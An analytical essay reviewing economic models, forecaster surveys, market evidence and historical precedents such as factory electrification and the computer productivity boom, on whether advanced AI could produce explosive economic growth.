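Without new ideas, every doubling of machines and AI workers takes ten years and growth stays at 7.2 percent a year. With new ideas, growth is 9.6 percent a year during the first doubling, 12 percent during the second and 15 percent during the third. If growth kept accelerating this way, output would become infinite after about fifty years, so something missing from the example would have to slow it down.

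Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still speeds up if doubling everything firms can build raises output by more than about 60 percent, even if output doesn't fully double. Land and other things that firms can't build can therefore limit output somewhat without preventing the acceleration.

Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Using 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow by 30 percent a year. But the brain may do ten times as much computing as they assume, in which case an AI worker would cost $150,000 and their formula would give growth of about 6 percent.

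The formula also treats the $15,000 as the price of an AI worker that lasts, but by Erdil and Besiroglu's own chip figures it pays for only about one year of the worker's computing. A chip with three years of electricity costs $60,000 and does the work of about 1.6 brains, so a worker that lasts three years costs about $37,500. If the economy also has to replace 30 percent of its AI workers and machines each year, that price would have to fall to about $5,600 before investing 20 percent of output gave 30 percent growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, so this would take about seven years, until around 2030, which delays their result by some years but does not overturn it.

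Many AI workers would also need robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. Adding that cost to the original $15,000 would cut growth in their formula from 30 percent to about 7 percent, although robots should get cheaper as factories build more of them.

Energy and land wouldn't stop this growth soon. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does now, output could grow about a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30 percent growth a year.

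It's less clear that anyone could build power stations, mines and chip factories so quickly. At 30 percent growth, the economy would need to double its energy supply every 2.6 years unless it became more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that 30 percent isn't far beyond what China has achieved, especially with AI to help. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and once reached about 15 percent. But it grew that fast partly by installing machines that other countries had already developed. An economy of AI workers would have to develop and build new kinds of machines at twice China's best pace.

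### A burst of automation

Automation could also make growth explosive for a while even if it only caused a level effect. Suppose people keep a fraction *f* of all tasks and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output then rises by the factor:

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people keep 10 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold when all the people and machines from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. The weak-links formula gives only a tenfold rise for the same numbers because it leaves those people and machines idle.

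A hundredfold rise in output would mean growth of 58 percent a year if it took ten years and 12 percent if it took forty. If σ is one third and people keep a quarter of all tasks, output rises just eightfold, and growth averages at least 30 percent a year only if the change takes less than eight years.

Most of the growth would come late. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over 1 percent of the original tasks every year. In the first ten years, this adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth. Output grows by 15 percent a year as the human share of tasks falls from 20 to 10 percent, and by 32 percent a year as it falls from 10 to 5 percent. Growth speeds up because each task that AI takes over near the end frees a large share of workers for the few tasks left. Slow growth in the early years is therefore weak evidence about growth near the end.

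Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than the one about AI workers, partly because no one can supply unlimited amounts of anything. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. They also had no good way to estimate how many tasks people would keep.

That number depends partly on whether people can trust AI. If developers can't solve the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, firms may keep people in charge of important decisions even when AI could make them. Erdil and Besiroglu say that having people keep 25 percent of all tasks for this reason could plausibly prevent explosive growth if σ were about one third. They consider both numbers pessimistic, but they think 25 percent is easier to believe if alignment proves difficult.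 The range Jones and Tonetti draw on for σ also includes one third.

### Research without more people

In the standard theory of how research drives growth, rich countries kept growing at about 2 percent a year because they kept adding researchers. Ideas get harder to find as easy ones run out, so a constant number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on population growth. If AI could do research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the population.

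But better AI researchers alone might not be enough to accelerate growth. Based on estimates from Bloom and colleagues, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes almost nine times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If that doubling also made AI researchers twice as productive, they would still do far less research than needed. For growth to accelerate, the economy would also have to use its extra output to build many more AI researchers.

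This explains why Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of full automation, find that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the rise in growth but might not cause it alone.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that help one another. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

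Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields, with settings based on recent AI progress. Growth accelerates so much that output becomes infinite within six years, and the model breaks down. They say that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Sceptics mainly doubt that automation will spread that quickly.

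More AI researchers also won't help much if they have to wait for one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers speed up a project only if they can divide it into useful pieces, work on them at the same time and put the results together. Standard growth models assume that any number of researchers can do this. Even with this limit, the essay calls a technological explosion probable.

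Physical experiments slow research down too. As in the earlier example with two tasks, if thinking and experiments matter equally and σ is 0.5, ten times as much thinking without more experiments raises research output by only 82 percent. AI might choose better experiments or replace some with simulations, but a trial to find out whether a drug still works after two years has to run for at least two years.

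### From scenarios to growth rates

In GATE, the Epoch AI model mentioned earlier, growth may exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of useful tasks automated. Epoch AI's June 2025 summary of the model also gives a growth rate of 23 percent for 2027. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who wrote the summary, considered that forecast far too aggressive and extremely unlikely to come true.

In the more cautious version of the model, which was meant to be more realistic, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose tasks to AI can't move to others. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around the time of full automation. But neither version accounts for slow adoption of AI or the robots needed for physical work.

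GATE also recommends investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project planned to invest $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they accept that investors may instead see obstacles the model leaves out. With such a large gap, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model computers taking over more complex tasks as computing power grows. If there are always enough harder tasks left, people keep working and wages can rise indefinitely. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually do them all. They consider full automation within about twenty years and, in a more aggressive scenario, within five. Growth can reach 18 percent a year, but wages collapse when machines can do everything.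 The speed is mostly an assumption, since Korinek and Suh choose the date of full automation instead of predicting it.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. They think five are unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce resources, slow automation, alignment problems and faulty statistics. They think the other four, including a preference for goods and services produced by people, are very unlikely to prevent it. Still, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about 50 percent if AI can do nearly all human work, because many small risks add up. For example, if five independent obstacles each had a 10 percent chance of preventing it and four others each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of avoiding all nine would be about 54 percent.

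### Is AI research speeding up?

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

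The estimate is uncertain and comes mainly from an index that combines results on many AI tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the main figure to 1.4. METR also relied on evidence outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

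Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new kind of model can produce a burst of progress without starting a lasting cycle of AI improving AI.

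If AI did double Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

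Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra sees as support for the factor of ten, though she calls that figure very uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a labour speed-up of about three times, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

AI may also be using up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then slows down. They wrote in April, and that autumn METR found no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis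 of the bottlenecks, so METR's finding is hard to judge.

METR also measures public models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on a newer, harder set of tasks, by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for another year, the time horizon would pass 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

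The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are how long the tasks would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an experienced employee. A model with a time horizon of a week can't necessarily do a week of a lawyer's work, because that work depends on clients and earlier conversations.

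Models have been weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is an important part of research, so people may keep that job for some time after AI can run most of the experiments.

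The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so they are not independent evidence of fast progress.

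### From AI companies to the rest of the economy

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up. The work happens on computers, many results are easy to check, and the company that builds the model can use it immediately. An AI researcher doesn't need a licence from a medical board or permission from a client. Faster research could soon give a hospital better models, but it wouldn't settle who is liable when those models make mistakes.

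Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, research feedback adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because AI boosts research mainly by making the economy richer. The model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could develop better AI or suddenly multiply research in other fields. Either could make the effect much larger.

Suppose AI made research ten times as productive in every field overnight, and TFP would otherwise have grown 1 percent a year. A rough calculation using the estimates from Bloom and colleagues suggests that TFP would be about 31 percent higher after five years than without AI. But if AI did only the thinking ten times as fast, and experiments limited the gain in research productivity to 82 percent, TFP would be less than 4 percent higher. That is an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, which is far from explosive. The result therefore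 depends heavily on whether AI can also speed up experiments, which in much of science would take robots and new laboratories.

Better AI should still raise growth directly by doing more tasks at lower cost. At twice the old pace, developers would make six years' progress in three. In Korinek and colleagues' terms, this would raise *m* and *a* sooner, while *d* would still depend on people and organisations. Rapid progress at Anthropic therefore makes the fast scenarios more likely, but it isn't evidence that the rest of the economy will keep up.

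Weak demand could also interrupt the growth. AI workers don't buy food or holidays, but their owners can buy goods, chips and power stations with the income that once went to human workers. A slump is still possible if frightened workers cut their spending while owners save more than firms want to invest. Central banks can cut interest rates and governments can give people money, so demand need not stay weak for long. Most growth models leave this problem out by assuming that firms invest everything people save.

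Governments could slow growth more deliberately. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would work for long, because any country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control. They also point out that England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got them out anyway.

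But England was trying to keep its machines from foreigners, and wanted its own factories to use them. A government that wants to limit AI in its own hospitals and courts has an easier job, and it doesn't need other countries to agree. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such rules could delay AI's effects. Their estimate is for growth by 2100, so a twenty-year delay barely changes it, but that delay could keep growth close to normal until the late 2040s.

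## What economists, forecasters and financial markets expect

Most economists don't expect explosive growth, even if AI becomes extremely capable by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to forecast US growth, employment and inequality. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each participant about eight hours.

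About 3 percent of the invited experts finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than the invited economists as a whole, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers had tried to recruit. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, nonetheless calls the participating economists leading ones. Karger and colleagues gave some economists' answers more weight to correct for differences in experience and region, which changed the results very little.

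### Three levels of capability

Each person gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving taxis anywhere a person can; doing the dishes as fast as a person | 47% |
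| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days; helping in any home or factory | 14% |

The scenarios describe capability, not adoption. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

AI experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar probabilities. One part of the slow scenario has probably come true four years early, since the best models' time horizon on METR's software tasks was well over a working day by November 2026. Expectations may already have been rising during the survey. The median economist on another panel, which answered a shorter version in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey.

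### Growth forecasts

People forecast average growth over two five-year periods, both overall and on the assumption that AI progress is rapid. These are the median answers, in percent a year:

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
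| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The overall forecast of 2.5 percent is slightly optimistic compared with those from government agencies, banks and other organisations. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine such forecasts, eight of which are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

If AI progress is slow, the median economist expects growth of 2.0 percent in the late 2040s. Rapid progress raises that to 3.5 percent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. So the typical economist in the survey expects something close to the diffusion-limited scenario if AI becomes very capable. (The boost over an economy with no AI at all would be a little larger, because the slow scenario includes some useful AI.)

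The economists were much less sure about growth after rapid AI progress. Their typical range for annual growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent, with a 10 percent chance that growth falls below the range and a 10 percent chance that it rises above it. The AI experts' range is 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. Some thought that rapid AI progress could reduce growth by causing unrest or putting many people out of work. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

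The forecasts for 2025–29 are less cautious than they look, because they average over years before AI has had much effect. Korinek and colleagues' growth rates of 5.4 percent in their substantial scenario and 15.4 percent in their extreme one are for the final year only. Their averages over the same five years are roughly 3.6 and 7.5 percent, so the economists' 3.3 percent is fairly close to the substantial scenario. But averaging can't explain why the economists expect only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, when very capable AI would have had almost twenty years to spread.

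The survey's design may also have lowered the forecasts. The website prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates.

### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how the same AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement is about the economic effects rather than the AI. They quote Tom Cunningham, who compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

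Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and measured its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They then split the variance for 2025–29 growth into four parts:

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
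| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, not from disagreement among them. They disagreed almost entirely about how much growth a given level of AI would produce. The same was true of the AI experts. Disagreement about AI's effect on growth accounted for 14.3 percent of the variance in their forecasts, and disagreement about AI progress accounted for 0.5 percent.

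Economists disagree about the probability of rapid AI progress, but a rough calculation shows that this has little effect on their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. They typically expected growth to be about 1 percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so a 13-point difference in probability changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the moderate scenario differ by much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.2 to 3.0 percent.

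But if they had all expected 15 percent growth after rapid progress, the same gap in probability would have changed their forecasts by about 1.7 points, and most of the disagreement would have been about AI. Karger and colleagues give a similar example with two imaginary forecasters, in which the choice of scenario accounts for 89 percent of the variance. The paper's finding therefore depends on the respondents' belief that even very capable AI would add little to growth.

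The results depend partly on who answered. In the February panel, the median computer scientist expected 5 percent growth in 2025–29 if AI progress was rapid, while the median economist expected 3 percent. A quarter of the computer scientists expected at least 9.3 percent. The survey probably missed people with the most extreme views about AI progress, such as the AI Futures Project's forecasters. The calculation also capped growth at 10 percent, so it could not fully reflect forecasts of explosive growth.

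The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy, because it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. Since moderate progress adds only about 0.6 percentage points to their growth forecasts, that range changes forecast growth by about a quarter of a point. This weakens the finding but probably doesn't reverse it.

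The wording of the rapid scenario is a bigger problem. It describes AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks, so the remaining tasks could still limit growth, whereas the case for explosive growth mostly assumes that AI and robots can do nearly everything. The scenario also stops at 2030, so two people who accept it may imagine very different AI in 2050. Even for 2030, many respondents departed from the description, usually by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

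People may also accept a description of very capable AI without working out what it would mean. Cunningham (2026) writes in a draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that, if it did, things would "go bananas".

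Karger and colleagues are probably right about most economists. Cunningham's explanation better fits the much larger gap between published forecasts, because Acemoglu assumes AI won't be much better than today's, while Korinek and Suh assume it will eventually do every job. To test both views properly, a survey would have to ask economists how fast the economy would grow if AI and robots could do every job as cheaply as a person. If they still said 3.5 percent, their dispute with those who expect explosive growth would clearly be about economics.

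### What US adults expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new kind of job. They then ran each person's answers through their model instead of asking for a growth forecast.

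The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, from routine emails to fairly demanding work. They expect people to use AI for only 40 percent of the work it can do, and expect it to cut the time that work takes by about a third. In the model, the median result is growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030.

About 30 percent of adults thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it would cut the time by at least half. 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. The middle half of the growth results ranges from 3 to 10 percent.

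Members of the public who forecast growth directly in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a median of only 2.4 percent. Part of the difference comes from the dates, because 5.3 percent in the final year corresponds to an average of about 3.6 percent over 2025–29. The rest could come from the model, the change in opinion between the two surveys, or differences in who answered. Only 3,259 adults answered all five of Korinek and colleagues' questions, and they may think differently about AI from those who chose "not sure".

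People may also have trouble turning their beliefs about AI into a growth rate. A person can think that AI will do most office tasks and still forecast 2.4 percent growth, because that is roughly what growth has been. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham 2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus likewise expected rapid progress in AI but little change in economic measures.

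### Long-term interest rates

Financial markets offer evidence from people who lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy.

Suppose you expect to be ten times richer in fifteen years. You have little reason to save, since an extra $1,000 will mean much less to you then than it does now. You might even want to borrow. If most people felt this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula for the real interest rate is:

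*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, *ρ* (rho) measures impatience, and *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *γ* at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent.

If investors were certain that growth would be 2 percent for ten years and then 15 percent for twenty, average growth over the thirty years would be 10.7 percent, and the thirty-year interest rate should be 11.7 percent. A belief in a lasting 1 to 2 point boost to growth would raise the rate by only 1 to 2 points, and heavy government borrowing could just as easily cause a rise of that size.

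The risk of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who might not be alive in thirty years have less reason to save. So high rates alone would not show whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction.

In the post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In October 2025, Cunningham wrote that rates still hadn't risen in the way their argument predicts. His observation predates the rapid AI progress of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what investors expect now.

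Low rates also tell us less about *uncertain* investors. On the same assumptions, the promise of a dollar in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays normal, but only 3 cents if growth takes off. If investors see a 10 percent chance of a takeoff, they will pay about 37 cents:

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.37

That price corresponds to an interest rate of about 3.3 percent, barely higher than the 3 percent without AI. Even a 50 percent chance of explosive growth raises the rate only to about 5 percent. The bond is worth most in the future where people are poorest, so that future largely determines its price. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but investors could still think it has a 10 or 20 percent chance.

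People who expect rapid growth would not necessarily save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, people who expect AI to lead to a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to their lives might save heavily now to afford it. A worker who expects to lose her job to AI also has a reason to save, even if the economy as a whole is about to boom.

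The model by Korinek and colleagues shows how much the prediction depends on saving behaviour. In their extreme scenario, the return on capital after depreciation rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, despite very fast growth. The model doesn't link returns to people's expectations of becoming richer, and they say that adding this link could raise returns substantially.

### Share prices

Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. These effects push share prices in opposite directions, so a high stock market doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect a boom. If profits grow forever at rate *g* and investors discount them at rate *r*, shares are worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times next year's profits. With *γ* at 1, *r* is always 1 percentage point above *g*, so the multiple is the same whether growth is 2 percent or 15 percent.

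Differences in how investors value companies could be more informative. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected AI that could replace human workers, they would pay more for companies that own such AI or supply what it needs, and less for companies that AI could replace, especially those whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. Higher interest rates would also reduce the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future.

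Even this pattern wouldn't clearly show which scenario is happening. An AI company can become very valuable by taking customers from other software companies, without the economy growing faster. Chip makers can also earn large profits from a shortage that lasts only a few years. A stronger sign of rapid automation would be high valuations for AI companies and their suppliers together with a large rise in long-term real interest rates. But heavy government borrowing during an ordinary technology boom could produce the same combination.

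## What electricity, computers and the Industrial Revolution suggest

People who expect AI to raise growth slowly often point to electricity and computers, which took decades to have much effect on productivity. Those who expect explosive growth point to the Industrial Revolution and the East Asian booms, when economies began to grow several times faster. Both sides have the history roughly right, so they mostly disagree about which of these cases AI resembles.

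### How factories electrified

A nineteenth-century factory usually ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines below. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that order was bad for the work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

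US manufacturers probably first ran machines on electric motors in 1883. They replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a firm could shut down a department it wasn't using. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so even a 25 percent saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

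The bigger gain came from unit drive, which gives every machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, owners could arrange the machines in the order the work was done, install cranes and let in daylight. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories. A 1901 summary of manufacturers' reports, which Devine quotes, reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

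Many engineers expected unit drive to become the usual method by 1904, but it did so only during the late 1910s and the 1920s. Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for the delay in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes passages in which David argues that it didn't pay to replace old factories that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to work out new designs for many kinds of plant, one site at a time. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around the motor, and cheap power from utilities became widely available only in the 1910s. Utilities tried to speed up adoption. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending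 motors to manufacturers and installing them for free, much as OpenAI now sends engineers to its customers.

The gains were large when they came. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth fell back to about 2 percent a year after 1929. In the whole private economy, TFP grew by about 2 percent a year over the 1919 to 1929 period. The speedup in manufacturing reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but electricity wasn't the only possible one. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to get more from each worker.

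Like the electric motor, AI is easiest to use at first in an existing process. A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. But the firm doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out or a power line to arrive, because AI reaches it over the internet on computers it already owns. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it reached the cities. They expect some companies to need costly work on their data before AI can handle complex jobs. That is a smaller obstacle than rebuilding a factory, but a firm whose old process works has the same reason to delay as factory owners had.

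### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's *Computer and Dynamo* argues that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric generators.

Computers were less widespread in 1987 than they looked. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates that computers provided 0.56 percent of the service firms got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. He compares the late 1980s to the start of the twentieth century, when factories had just begun to electrify.

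The economist Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation. Between 1987 and 1993, computer hardware and software earned only about 1.6 percent of GDP. The stock of both grew by 15 to 17 percent a year, so they contributed about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth (1.6 percent of roughly 16). The same reasoning applies to AI today, which people use for about 1.4 percent of the economy's work by Korinek and colleagues' estimate. A technology used that little can't raise GDP much. David accepts Sichel's arithmetic but says it can't explain why TFP growth had nearly stopped, since even a small contribution from computers should have added to growth from everything else.

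David blames part of the delay on how firms used personal computers. In the 1970s, suppliers had begun to sell systems designed for one job, such as producing contracts or running a newspaper. Personal computers with general software replaced most of these in the 1980s. People used PCs to make better-looking reports and slides, and offices had to hire support staff, but firms organised work much as before. Many used their new machines as terminals for the old mainframe. Chatbots could cause a similar delay, because they are also general tools that each worker can use without anyone changing the job.

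The boom came about a decade after Solow's remark. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for US business, in percent a year:

| | Labour productivity | From more capital per hour | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

(The remainder comes from a more skilled workforce. Many economists date the boom from 1995 to 2004 instead, which changes the averages a little.)

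Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, finds that the productivity slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis, in the industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He describes it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains.

Computers seem to have raised the level of labour productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Productivity grew 1.6 points faster for eight years, which left it about 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and then the boost ended. This is the closest precedent for the diffusion-limited scenario, because the boost falls within its range of 1 to 2 points, but it also gives reason to doubt that such a boost would last twenty years. Computers probably don't account for all 1.6 points, since other things changed in those years too.

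AI prices are falling, as computer prices did, but that may not matter much on its own. Appel and colleagues found that companies using Claude through their own software weren't very sensitive to price, and that the most common tasks tended to be expensive. At least in 2025, firms seemed to care more about whether the AI could do the job.

The biggest difference is that AI may be able to do some of the work of reorganising an office, which a computer in 1987 couldn't help with.

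### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) note that firms adopting a broad technology spend heavily on things that accountants mostly don't count as assets, such as new procedures, trained staff and custom software. This spending uses labour immediately, but the resulting output comes later.

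Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. Ten of them spend two years building an online ordering system instead of making goods. The system then brings in an extra $300,000 a year.

| | Workers making goods | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Uncounted investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | 0 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $1.0 million a year |
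| Year 3 onwards | 100 | $10.3 million | $103,000 | 0 |

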